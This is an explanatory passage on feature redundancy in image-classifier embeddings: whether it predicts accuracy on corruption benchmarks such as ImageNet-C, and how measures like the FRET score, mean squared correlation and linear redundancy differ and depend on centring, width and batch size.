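# Feature redundancy in neural network embeddings and accuracy under corruption

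## What is feature redundancy, and what would it mean for it to predict robustness?

Feature redundancy is how well some features in a neural network's embedding can be predicted from others. In an image classifier, the embedding is a list of numbers that most of the layers compute from an image, and the last layer turns that list into a score for each class. Each position in the list is a feature, a variable that takes one value for each image.

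ResNet-18, a widely used image network, has 512 features in its embedding, so a set of *n* images gives a table with *n* rows and 512 columns. *FRET* (You, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap between those columns, or feature redundancy, for increasingly damaged images and found that it grew with the damage. Accuracy falls as damage grows, so redundancy may track accuracy. If it does, the operator of a deployed model could notice a drop in accuracy without checking the model's answers, because computing redundancy takes no labels. The operator might even repair the model by reducing redundancy. Both uses concern robustness, which is how well a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs stop resembling its training data.

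A toy embedding with three features and five images shows what overlap looks like.

| Feature | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

B nearly copies A. Their correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relation, is 0.997. The line B = 0.96 × A + 0.12 never misses B by more than 0.2, so anyone who knows A gains almost nothing from B. C has a correlation of only 0.10 with A and 0.02 with B. The three columns hold roughly two columns' worth of information, and one common score, the average squared correlation over all pairs, comes to 0.33. (It would be 0 for three unrelated features and 1 for three copies.)

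A feature can be redundant with several others together even when its correlation with each one is only moderate. If B were instead the sum of A and C, its correlation with each would be 0.74, but A and C together would determine it exactly.

The score of 0.33 also depends on the five images in the table, and the same network could get a quite different score on other images. A redundancy score describes a network together with a set of inputs, which is much of the reason it is hard to interpret.

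### The corruption benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from three test sets of artificially damaged photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
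- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph, ranging from barely changed to badly damaged. The corruptions are meant only for testing, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on them and supplied four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning methods.

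CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same 15 corruption types and five severities to the test images of CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. Each test set has 10,000 images, which are much smaller, at 32 by 32 pixels.

Reported figures for these sets are not always comparable. On ImageNet-C the usual number is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For a corruption type *c*, one adds up the model's error rates *E* over the five severities *s* and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image network:

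$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}}$$

The mCE is the average over the 15 types. The division keeps hard corruptions such as fog from outweighing easy ones such as brightness. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, has an mCE of 76.7%, which is not its error rate. Its accuracy is 39.2% on ImageNet-C and about 76% on clean images.

On the CIFAR sets, researchers usually report the plain error rate averaged over corruption types and severities. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports average error rates of 29.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 55.6% on CIFAR-100-C for four architectures with standard training. Work on adapting models to test data often uses only severity 5, as *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does, following earlier papers. An experiment at one severity cannot show how redundancy changes with severity.

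Relative mCE counts only the rise in error above the model's clean error. By this measure, ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images mainly because it makes fewer mistakes on all images, so comparisons of models on these benchmarks have to account for clean error.

### Distribution shift and adaptation

Corruption is one way test data can differ from training data. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes it as covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while the relation between input and label, *p(y | x)*, stays the same. A photograph of a frog in fog is an unusual input, but its correct label is still "frog".

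In label shift, the class frequencies *p(y)* change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, *p(x | y)*, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of diagnosing disease from symptoms, where a disease may become more common without any change in the symptoms it causes. Real shifts often combine label shift and covariate shift. The distinction matters for redundancy because correlations between features depend on the mix of classes as well as on image quality. A batch of mostly dogs can have a different redundancy score from a varied batch, even if no image in either is corrupted. According to You and colleagues, their simplest method, which only minimises redundancy, works under covariate shift but not under label shift.

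Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each channel of activations (the network's intermediate values), divide by a standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and offset. The mean and standard deviation normally come from the training images, so they are wrong for corrupted images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) re-estimated them from the corrupted images, without labels, in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. With batches of only eight images, combining the new estimates with the training statistics gave 48.6%.

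That repair is a simple case of test-time adaptation, which means updating a trained model, called the source model, on unlabelled test data as the data arrive. Many methods change some of the weights as well as the normalisation statistics. Tent, for example, lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, which makes them more confident. This helps only as long as confident predictions tend to be correct. Otherwise, the model can collapse and assign every image to the same class.

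*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that batch normalisation makes adaptation unstable when batches are small, mix several corruptions, or come mostly from a few classes. Group and layer normalisation, which do not compute statistics across the batch, were more stable in its tests, though models that use them can still collapse.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Redundancy predicts accuracy" can mean any of the following:

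- **(a)** For one model, test sets with higher redundancy have lower accuracy.
- **(b)** During adaptation of one model, accuracy rises as redundancy falls.
- **(c)** Among different models, those with less redundant embeddings are more accurate on corrupted data.

They have different uses. Someone monitoring a deployed model needs (a). Someone who wants to adapt a model by reducing redundancy needs a causal version of (b), because adaptation changes many things at once, and redundancy and robustness could move together without one causing the other. Someone choosing between models, or designing one, needs (c).

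The measurement by You and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C supports (a), as does a result from He, Guo and Jin (2026) in *Decoupling Stability and Plasticity for Multi-Modal Test-Time Adaptation*. They corrupted either the sound or the picture fed to an audio-video classifier, found higher redundancy in the features of the corrupted input, and reported a strong correlation between redundancy and accuracy.

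But (a) is easy to satisfy, because any quantity that grows steadily with damage will track the error rate, including the severity level itself. Schneider and colleagues, for example, measured how far the means and variances of ResNet-50's activations on corrupted images were from those on clean images. This distance also tracked the error rate closely, especially within a single group of corruptions.

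The evidence for (b) is less clear. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu et al.) tracked redundancy as a ResNet-50 with group normalisation adapted to images with Gaussian noise. At severity 5, redundancy stayed flat while accuracy improved, then rose sharply when the model collapsed. In a vision transformer, redundancy did fall while accuracy improved. A jump in redundancy therefore accompanied collapse, but accuracy could also improve without a fall in redundancy, so these results don't fully support (b).

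None of these results bears on (c), because each follows a single model at a time. The gap is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose two models, P and Q, face the same corrupted images at three severities:

| Severity | P: redundancy | P: accuracy | Q: redundancy | Q: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 85% | 0.05 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 70% | 0.08 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 45% | 0.12 | 62% |

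Within each column, (a) holds, because every rise in a model's redundancy comes with a drop in its accuracy. But (c) fails in every row, where Q is both the more redundant model and the more accurate one. Severity drives both quantities in the columns. It destroys detail that the classifier needs and also makes features move together, but neither effect has to cause the other. Within a row, severity is constant, so only the difference between the models remains, and the more redundant model could be either more or less accurate.

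Pooling all six points gives a correlation of about −0.47 between redundancy and accuracy. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that less redundant models are more robust, but in this example the more redundant models are more robust at every severity.

Rain creates a similar correlation in a city. On wet days more people carry umbrellas and there are more road accidents, so the number of umbrellas in use predicts accidents fairly well. This does not mean that cities whose residents own more umbrellas have more dangerous roads, or that taking umbrellas away would prevent accidents.

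A fair test of (c) therefore compares models on the same corrupted images and adjusts for their accuracy on uncorrupted ones. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures and evaluated them on 172 pairs of ordinary and shifted datasets. Of the measures available from ordinary test data, accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy under shift. After adjusting for it, they found that the other measures, such as calibration and resistance to adversarial attack, added little to the prediction.

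Redundancy was not among the measures tested, so it might predict robustness better than they did. To show this, it would have to predict robustness among models of similar clean accuracy. This requirement is strictest on corruption benchmarks, because Wenzel and colleagues found that performance on artificially corrupted images resembled clean performance much more closely than it resembled performance under natural shifts.

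### Why intuition points both ways

The argument against redundancy is that it wastes capacity. If 100 of 512 features repeat what the others carry, the network could have used those 100 to represent something else. He and colleagues say that each dimension should ideally capture an independent factor of variation, and that distribution shift disrupts this by making features respond similarly to the same noise.

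The opposite intuition is that overlap protects a network, just as a message sent twice survives the loss of one copy. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that larger networks did better on ImageNet-C. Replacing a DenseNet-121 with the larger DenseNet-161 cut the mCE from 73.4% to 66.4%. They suggested that "more redundancy" was part of the reason, but they varied network size and did not measure redundancy. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) offer more direct evidence in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They found that the last layer of wide, well-trained networks splits into groups of features that carry the same information with independent noise, and that averaging over these groups improves accuracy.

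Neuroscientists have had the same argument. In the 1950s Horace Barlow proposed that the brain recodes sensory signals to remove redundancy, using Claude Shannon's idea of redundancy as wasted channel capacity. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow withdrew his emphasis on economy. The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex has around a billion neurons, so redundancy probably increases between the two. He also accepted that redundancy makes it possible to correct errors in a noisy channel.

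In later theory, the answer depends on the noise. *Bayesian efficient coding* (Park and Pillow, 2026) recounts that a code maximising information should decorrelate its inputs when the signal is strong compared with the noise, and smooth over neighbouring inputs when the signal is weak. The paper adds that decorrelation can be a disadvantage even at low noise if large errors are penalised especially heavily.

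Where the noise enters also matters. Copies of a feature help when each has its own errors, because the errors then tend to cancel. Fog or blur damages the image before the network computes any features, so it can push all the copies in the same direction.

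## How is redundancy between features measured?

Every measure starts from the feature table *Z*, which has *n* rows for the images and *D* columns for the features. Some measures compare the columns two at a time and reduce the resulting *D* × *D* matrix to one number. Others use a model to predict each column from all the remaining ones. The choice of measure matters because the same embedding can score almost zero on one and the maximum on another.

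### Pairwise scores

You and colleagues use the simplest score. They divide each column of *Z* by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which gives a scaled table $\tilde Z$, and then compute the FRET score:

$$R_s = \lVert \tilde Z^\top \tilde Z - I \rVert_1 = \sum_{i \neq j} \left| \tilde z_i \cdot \tilde z_j \right|$$

Here $\tilde z_i$ is column *i* of the scaled table and *I* is the identity matrix. The product $\tilde Z^\top \tilde Z$ is the feature overlap matrix. Each entry is the cosine of the angle between two columns, which is 1 if one column is a positive multiple of the other, −1 if it is a negative multiple, and 0 if they are at right angles. Each column's cosine with itself is 1, so subtracting *I* sets the diagonal to zero. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the remaining entries. This sum counts each pair twice and is not averaged, so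 it ranges from 0 to *D*(*D* − 1), which is 261,632 for the 512 features of ResNet-18.

Unlike a correlation coefficient, a cosine is calculated without subtracting the column means. In the toy embedding, A and C have a correlation of 0.10 but a cosine of 0.84 because all their entries are positive. The FRET score of the whole embedding is therefore 5.33 out of a possible 6.

The supplement to the FRET paper defines redundancy differently. In a proof of a bound on generalisation error, You and colleagues subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which turns the cosines into correlations. (The score also needs to be divided by *n*, a step they include in their covariance matrix but omit from the score.) This version gives 2.23 for the toy embedding. Their plot of redundancy against corruption severity refers to the uncentred formula.

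Both definitions follow SOFT, an earlier method for choosing a subset of features. SOFT builds the same kind of matrix, learns which of its entries are informative, groups the correlated features and keeps one from each group. The FRET score doesn't separate useful overlaps from useless ones, so it counts every off-diagonal entry as redundancy.

He and colleagues use the mean squared correlation instead:

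$$R = \frac{1}{D(D-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} r_{ij}^2$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the Pearson correlation between features *i* and *j* over a batch of inputs. *R* ranges from 0 to 1 and was 0.33 for the toy embedding. Its square root is a typical size for the correlation between two features, so an *R* of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. In their audio-video classifier, He and colleagues treat one input stream as corrupted when its *R* is at least 0.05 higher than the other's.

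The score is adapted from Niu and colleagues, who divide the same sum by *D* − 1 only. Their values are therefore *D* times as large and range from 0 to *D*. For the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, an *R* of 0.05 corresponds to 102.4 on their scale.

The treatment of constant features can change *R*. A feature that takes the same value for every input in the batch has no variance, so its correlations are undefined. He et al. drop such features before computing *R*. If they kept them and counted their correlations as zero, 68 constant features out of 768 would lower *R* by 17%.

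When Niu and colleagues use *R* to monitor a model, each row represents an image from the current batch. When they minimise *R*, each row is instead the average embedding of a class, partly because correlations can't be computed from a batch of one image.

Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, define a close relative, the average absolute covariance:

$$AAC = \frac{1}{D(D-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left| r_{ij} \right|$$

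Each feature is first standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, so the covariance of two features is their correlation. AAC also runs from 0 to 1 and equals the centred version of the FRET score divided by *D*(*D* − 1).

*R* squares each correlation, so it gives more weight to strong correlations than AAC does and is better for finding duplicated features. Suppose that every pair of features in one embedding has a correlation of 0.1. A second embedding consists of ten equal groups of identical features, with no correlation between groups, so about a tenth of its pairs have a correlation of 1. Both embeddings have an AAC of about 0.1, but *R* is 0.01 for the first and about 0.1 for the second.

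### Predicting each feature from all the others

Pairwise scores can overlook a feature that depends on many others jointly. Zollikofer and colleagues therefore also measure how well a model can predict each feature from all the rest, an idea they adapt from work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues in the 1990s. For standardised features $X_1, \dots, X_D$, the predictability of feature *j* is

$$Pred_j = 1 - \min_F \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( F(X_{-j}) - X_j \right)^2 \right]$$

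where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the features except *j*, and *F* can be any function of them. Because $X_j$ has variance 1, a model that always guesses the mean has an expected squared error of 1, which gives a predictability of 0. A perfect prediction gives 1.

Nobody can search through all possible functions, so Zollikofer and colleagues narrow the search. Linear redundancy allows only weighted sums of the other features:

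$$LR = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \left( 1 - \min_b \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \Big( \sum_{i \neq j} b_i X_i - X_j \Big)^2 \right] \right)$$

The term in the large brackets is the share of a feature's variance that a linear regression on all the other features explains. Non-linear redundancy replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, $MLP_\theta$, whose weights θ minimise the error:

$$NLR = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \left( 1 - \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( MLP_\theta(X_{-j}) - X_j \right)^2 \right] \right)$$

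To estimate these quantities for a network with 512 features, Zollikofer and colleagues picked a random fifth of the features, about 102. For each one, they trained a predictor on 80% of the data and measured its error on the other 20%. Held-out data are essential because a regression with more features than images can fit its training data perfectly even when the features are unrelated. The linear predictor was a ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and the non-linear one had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The measurements took 30 minutes to two hours per dataset and method on one graphics card.

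For linear redundancy, a shortcut avoids most of that work. If the correlation matrix *C* has an inverse, the share of variance explained for feature *j* is

$$LR_j = 1 - \frac{1}{(C^{-1})_{jj}}$$

so one matrix inversion gives the values for all *D* features. The price is that no images are held out, which makes the shortcut safe only when there are many more images than features.

Zollikofer and colleagues prove that their measures always fall in the same order:

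$$0 \le AAC \le \sqrt{LR} \le \sqrt{NLR} \le 1$$

The proof starts with the average absolute correlation between a given feature and the others, which cannot exceed the largest absolute correlation. A linear regression on the most correlated feature alone explains a share of variance equal to the squared correlation, and a regression on all the other features explains at least as much. A neural network can match any linear regression with only two hidden ReLU units, which output max(*x*, 0), because max(*x*, 0) − max(−*x*, 0) = *x*.

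The square roots are needed because AAC averages correlations, while the other two measures are shares of variance and so behave like squared correlations. The mean squared correlation *R* fits into the same chain, with AAC² ≤ *R* ≤ LR. These inequalities hold for the ideal quantities, but a poorly trained predictor could give a non-linear redundancy below the linear one.

The measures also tend to rise and fall together. Across the image models that Zollikofer and colleagues tested, all trained without labels, the correlation was 0.90 between AAC and linear redundancy and 0.94 between linear and non-linear redundancy. But the inequality sets only a lower limit on linear redundancy. Linear redundancy must be zero if AAC is exactly zero, but it can take almost any value if AAC is tiny.

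### When the measures disagree

Zollikofer and colleagues give an example of the most extreme disagreement. Suppose that 511 features are independent, and that feature 512 is their sum divided by √511, which keeps its variance at 1. Linear redundancy is then 1, because every feature can be predicted perfectly from the others. Feature 512 is computed from the first 511, and each of those equals √511 times feature 512 minus the sum of the other 510.

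The pairwise scores barely register this. Feature 512 has a correlation of 1/√511, or about 0.044, with each of the others, and all the remaining correlations are zero. There are 130,816 pairs, so

$$AAC = \frac{511 \times 1/\sqrt{511}}{130{,}816} = \frac{\sqrt{511}}{130{,}816} \approx 0.00017$$

and *R* is smaller still, at about 0.000008. With 10,000 images, chance alone would give unrelated features an average absolute correlation of about 0.008, so nobody could detect this dependence from a measured AAC.

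Linear redundancy is not the better measure in every respect, because the pairwise scores better reflect how little of this embedding is redundant. The embedding holds 511 independent values in 512 positions, so only one position is wasted. Deleting feature 512 would reduce linear redundancy from 1 to 0.

The dependence is also fragile. If feature 512 picked up a little noise of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.05, linear redundancy would drop to about 0.44, because recovering any single feature means multiplying feature 512, noise included, by about 22.6. A high linear redundancy shows that features are predictable, but not how many of them a network could do without. (Discarding features and checking the accuracy is a more direct test of that.)

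Linear redundancy can also miss non-linear dependence. Let *X* and *Y* be independent standard normal variables, and let *W* = (*X*² − *Y*²)/2. All three pairwise correlations are zero, so AAC, *R* and linear redundancy are zero, yet *X* and *Y* determine *W* completely. Zollikofer and colleagues use this example to show that non-linear redundancy can be positive when linear redundancy is zero.

They put its value at 1, reasoning that any two of the variables determine the third. That is a mistake, though it does not affect their point. Knowing *Y* and *W* gives *X*² = 2*W* + *Y*², which fixes the size of *X* but not its sign. Both signs are equally likely, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0, which is no better than guessing the mean. The same goes for *Y*. Only *W* is predictable, so non-linear redundancy is 1/3. Even this measure misses dependence when the other features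 determine a feature's size but not its sign.

### Comparing correlations with noise

Even unrelated features usually show some correlation by chance when measured on a finite set of images. *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix* (Yavuz and Yanikoglu, 2025) accounts for this in its index by comparing the full set of off-diagonal values with the distribution that noise alone would produce.

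They first apply a standard statistical conversion, the Fisher transform, to each correlation:

$$z_{ij} = \sqrt{n-3} \; \operatorname{artanh}(r_{ij})$$

If the true correlation is zero, $z_{ij}$ approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The index, written ρ, is the energy distance between the $z_{ij}$ values and that distribution:

$$\rho = 2\,\mathbb{E}|z - G| - \mathbb{E}|z - z'| - \mathbb{E}|G - G'|$$

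Here *z* and *z′* are independent random draws from the transformed correlations, and *G* and *G′* are draws from the normal distribution. The first term is twice the average gap between a draw from one distribution and a draw from the other. The formula then subtracts the average gap between two draws from the same distribution, once for each distribution. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

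For a sense of scale, Yavuz and Yanikoglu measured the energy distance between the normal distribution and several others. It was 0.012 for a Laplace distribution with the same variance, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and 0.078 for a strongly skewed exponential distribution. Maximum mean discrepancy, a rival measure, was 0.0000 for the Laplace distribution, so it did not detect the difference. Yavuz and Yanikoglu treat an index below about 0.01 as a sign of an efficient embedding.

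"Zero redundancy" under this index means that the correlations look like sampling noise, not that they are all zero. If every measured correlation were exactly zero, all the $z_{ij}$ would be zero too, forming a spike instead of a bell curve, and the index would be about 0.47, far above the 0.01 threshold. An embedding whose features had been perfectly decorrelated on those images would therefore count as highly redundant. The index also depends on the number of images through the factor √(*n* − 3). If every true correlation were 0.02, the index would be about 0.02 with 100 images and 1.9 with 10,000.

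The same paper also gives a version of the index that does not use correlations. Yavuz and Yanikoglu add a layer that multiplies the hidden features *y* by a trainable matrix *C*, either between the hidden layer and the output or on a side branch. They argue that if the features carry separate information, *C* should be close to the identity matrix, with only noise off the diagonal. They therefore compute the index from the trained off-diagonal weights. Their algorithm subtracts the median weight, divides by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (a measure of spread that is not sensitive to outliers), and then computes the energy distance.

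Because of this standardisation, the version with trained weights measures the shape of the weight distribution but not how strongly the features are coupled. Multiplying every off-diagonal weight by ten would leave the index unchanged, and large weights would score zero if their distribution was bell-shaped.

Yavuz and Yanikoglu describe it as an engineering variant, but they use it in their algorithm listing and in the simulation from which they conclude that the index needs at least about 96 features to be stable. A reported value of ρ is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

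### A calculation with three features

Take three features with this correlation matrix:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Feature 1 has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with each other. The pairwise scores need only the six off-diagonal entries:

- FRET score, if all the features have mean zero: 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, out of a maximum of 6
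- Average absolute covariance: 2.4 / 6 = 0.4
- Mean squared correlation: 4 × 0.36 / 6 = 0.24 (or 0.72 with the division by *D* − 1 that Niu and colleagues use)

Measuring linear redundancy takes one regression per feature. Features 2 and 3 are uncorrelated, so the shares of feature 1's variance that they explain add up to 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72.

The regression for feature 2 is more interesting. Feature 1 alone would explain 0.36 of its variance, and feature 3 alone would explain nothing. Together, however, they give the best prediction

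$$\hat X_2 = 0.9375\, X_1 - 0.5625\, X_3$$

which explains 0.9375 × 0.6 = 0.5625 of the variance. Feature 3 helps because part of feature 1 reflects feature 3 and has nothing to do with feature 2, and subtracting some of feature 3 removes part of that distraction. By symmetry, the share for feature 3 is also 0.5625. Linear redundancy is the average of the three:

$$LR = \frac{0.72 + 0.5625 + 0.5625}{3} = 0.615$$

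The results follow the ordering, with AAC² at 0.16, *R* at 0.24 and linear redundancy at 0.615. The same three features could count as 24% or 62% redundant, depending on the measure. Non-linear redundancy cannot be calculated from a correlation matrix alone, but it would also be 0.615 if the features were jointly normal, because the best predictor would then be linear. The coupling-matrix index makes little sense here because three pairs are far too few to show the shape of a distribution.

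The measures also differ greatly in how much computation they require. Computing the correlation matrix takes roughly *nD*² multiplications, or 2.6 billion for 10,000 images and 512 features, which a modern graphics card can do in well under a second.

| Measure | Range | Subtracts feature means? | Pairwise or joint | Dependence detected | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRET score | 0 to *D*(*D* − 1) | No, except in the supplement's version | Pairwise | Linear, plus overlap due to non-zero means | One matrix product |
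| Mean squared correlation, *R* | 0 to 1 | Yes | Pairwise | Linear | One matrix product |
| Average absolute covariance | 0 to 1 | Yes | Pairwise | Linear | One matrix product |
| Linear redundancy | 0 to 1 | Yes | Joint | Linear | One regression per feature, or one matrix inversion |
| Non-linear redundancy | 0 to 1 | Yes | Joint | Linear and non-linear, if it helps predict the feature's value | One trained network per feature |
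| Coupling-matrix index, from correlations | 0 upwards | Yes | Pairwise | Linear, judged against sampling noise | One matrix product, then a comparison of *D*(*D* − 1)/2 values with a normal distribution |
| Coupling-matrix index, from trained weights | 0 upwards | No | Entries for pairs, trained jointly | Departures of the weights from a bell shape | Training an extra *D* × *D* layer |

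## How should a redundancy score be normalised?

A redundancy score can change even if the features predict one another exactly as well as before, because it also depends on the average size of the features, the number of features and images, and the classes the images come from. Any of these can change the score enough to hide an effect of corruption or create the appearance of one.

### Centring

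The formula that You and colleagues print for the FRET score does not subtract the feature means. If two independent features both follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, their product averages μ² and the square of each averages 2μ². With many images, the cosine between the two columns is therefore μ²/(2μ²) = 0.5, although their correlation is zero. An embedding of 512 such features would have a FRET score of about 130,816, half the maximum, despite having no redundancy.

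More generally, if two features have a correlation of *r* and the same ratio *a* of mean to standard deviation, then

$$\cos = \frac{a^2 + r}{a^2 + 1}$$

The cosine equals the correlation only if *a* is zero. For exponential features *a* is 1, and as *a* grows the cosine approaches 1 whatever the correlation is.

This matters for ResNet-18 because its embedding has no negative entries. The last block ends with a ReLU, and the network then averages each channel over all positions in the image. Averaging reduces a feature's spread without changing its mean, which increases *a*. If each feature were the average of four independent exponential values, the overlap between two independent features would be 0.8 instead of 0.5.

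The uncentred score can therefore rise just because images become more alike. Suppose uncorrelated features have a mean of 1, and heavy blur reduces their standard deviation across images from 0.5 to 0.3. The typical cosine rises from 0.80 to 0.92, and the FRET score rises by 15%. Re-estimating the batch normalisation statistics on the test images, as You and colleagues did for their plots of redundancy against corruption, does not prevent this. It fixes the total variance of a normalised channel, but not how much of that variance is between images rather than between positions within an image.

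The score can also miss real dependence. When no feature takes negative values, no cosine is negative, so taking absolute values has no effect and positive and negative correlations can cancel. With *a* = 1, a pair of features with a correlation of 0.4 has a cosine of 0.7, and a pair with a correlation of −0.4 has a cosine of 0.3. These add up to 1.0, the same as for two uncorrelated pairs with cosines of 0.5 each.

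In the supplement, You and colleagues do centre the features, and they justify this by pointing to batch and layer normalisation. But in ResNet-18 the final ReLU comes after the last batch normalisation layer and makes the means positive again. Layer normalisation centres the values within each image, whereas a correlation requires each feature to be centred across images. The README for the released code does not mention centring, so anyone reusing the score should check the code itself.

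### Width

The FRET score is a sum over pairs of features, so it grows with the number of pairs. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, which give 4,192,256 off-diagonal entries, compared with 261,632 for ResNet-18. If both networks had the same average overlap, ResNet-50's score would be about 16 times as high. Raw scores therefore can't be used to compare these two networks, both of which You and colleagues tested.

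The average absolute covariance and the mean squared correlation *R* are averages over pairs, which removes most but not all of the problem. Suppose every feature has exactly one perfect copy and is uncorrelated with all the others. Half the features are then superfluous at any width, but *R* is 1/(*D* − 1), which is 0.0020 for 512 features and 0.0005 for 2,048. Niu and colleagues divide by *D* − 1 only, which gives about 1 in both cases. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.1, *R* is 0.01 at both widths, while their version rises from 5.1 to 20.5.

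Averaging over pairs also dilutes joint dependence. Zollikofer and colleagues give an example in which one feature is the scaled sum of all the others. Going from 512 to 2,048 features cuts the average absolute covariance by a factor of eight, but linear redundancy stays at 1.

The word "normalised" does not specify which correction a paper uses. In the first version of the FRET paper, You et al. plotted "normalized redundancy scores" during adaptation but did not say how they had normalised them. The published version labels the plot "redundancy scores". They may have divided by the number of pairs or the score before adaptation, or rescaled each run's scores to between 0 and 1. The last option would make a drop of 1% look the same as a drop of 90%, since both curves would start at 1 and end at 0.

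### Batch size

Unrelated features look correlated in a small batch, and the size of this effect follows from geometry. Once its mean is subtracted, a column of *B* numbers sums to zero, which leaves *B* − 1 perpendicular directions in which it can point. Its squared cosines with those directions add up to 1, so a column pointing in a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/(*B* − 1) with each of them. The correlation between two features is the cosine between their centred columns. For independent Gaussian features, therefore,

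$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] = \frac{1}{B-1}$$

This is 0.016 for the batches of 64 that He and colleagues use and 0.008 for the batches of 128 in the FRET experiments. The features don't have to be Gaussian, as long as they are independent and the images are independent draws. For example, if two features are each active on one randomly chosen image out of 64, their correlation is 1 when they are active on the same image and −1/63 otherwise. The average squared correlation is again 1/63, or 0.016.

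Other measures have higher floors. The average absolute covariance of independent Gaussian features is about 0.10 at *B* = 64 and 0.07 at *B* = 128. Linear redundancy has an even higher floor if no images are held out. With 10,000 images and 512 independent features, regressing each feature on the other 511 explains about 5% of its variance by chance.

A batch with fewer images than features also imposes a hard minimum on *R*, which no embedding can go below. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$, are the variances of the standardised features along *D* perpendicular directions. They add up to *D*, because each standardised feature contributes a variance of 1. Their squares add up to the sum of all squared entries of the matrix, which is *D* from the diagonal plus *D*(*D* − 1)*R* from the rest. At most *B* − 1 eigenvalues can differ from zero, because the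 centred columns have only *B* − 1 directions available. The sum of squares is smallest when those eigenvalues are all equal, so

$$D + D(D-1)R \;\ge\; \frac{D^2}{B-1}$$

and therefore

$$R \;\ge\; \frac{D - B + 1}{(B-1)(D-1)}$$

For 512 features, the minimum *R* is 0.0139 at *B* = 64 and 0.0059 at *B* = 128. At *B* = 64, this minimum is only 12% below the value for independent features, so a low *R* measured on such a batch is mostly an effect of batch size.

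The same limit means that the FRET score, as printed, can make an embedding with four copies of every feature look less redundant than one with no redundancy. With 128 images and 512 features, the lowest possible score is 1,536, which an embedding reaches if its features form 128 groups of four identical copies, with the groups at right angles to each other. Independent Gaussian features with mean zero would score around 18,500 on the same batch. This happens because 512 columns cannot all be at right angles when there are only 128 images, and a sum of absolute values is lowest when the unavoidable overlap is concentrated in a few pairs.

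He and colleagues tested how batch size affects *R* using corrupted audio from VGGSound-C, a set of damaged video clips. The score varied when batches were small, but it was higher for corrupted data than for clean data at every size they tried. This supports their use of the score to compare the audio and video streams of the same batch. Both streams have the same number of examples, so the chance contribution is about the same in each and largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It would not cancel between batches of different sizes, such as 16 and 128.

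He and colleagues describe the variation at small batch sizes as statistical variance, but small batches also bias *R* upwards. Averaging the scores of 100 batches of 64 removes most of the variance but leaves the bias of 0.016. Reducing the bias requires pooling the images before computing the correlations. They suggest caching recent samples in a queue and computing *R* over this larger set, which would do this. During adaptation, however, some of the cached embeddings may come from an earlier state of the model, and a queue that spans a change of corruption mixes two kinds of data.

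Where pooling is impossible, an approximate correction is

$$R_{corrected} = \frac{(B-1)R - 1}{B-2}$$

which is zero on average for independent features and 1 for identical ones. It can be negative in a single batch.

Batch size also affects which features are included in the score, because He and colleagues mask near-constant ones. A feature that is active on 1% of images has a 53% chance of being inactive throughout a batch of 64, but almost no chance with a batch of 1,000. Corruption can also make features inactive. If the mask differs between clean and corrupted data, the two scores cover different sets of features.

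### The participation ratio

An *R* of 0.01 sounds negligible, but in a wide embedding it isn't. The participation ratio puts it on a more intuitive scale by counting the directions that effectively carry the variance:

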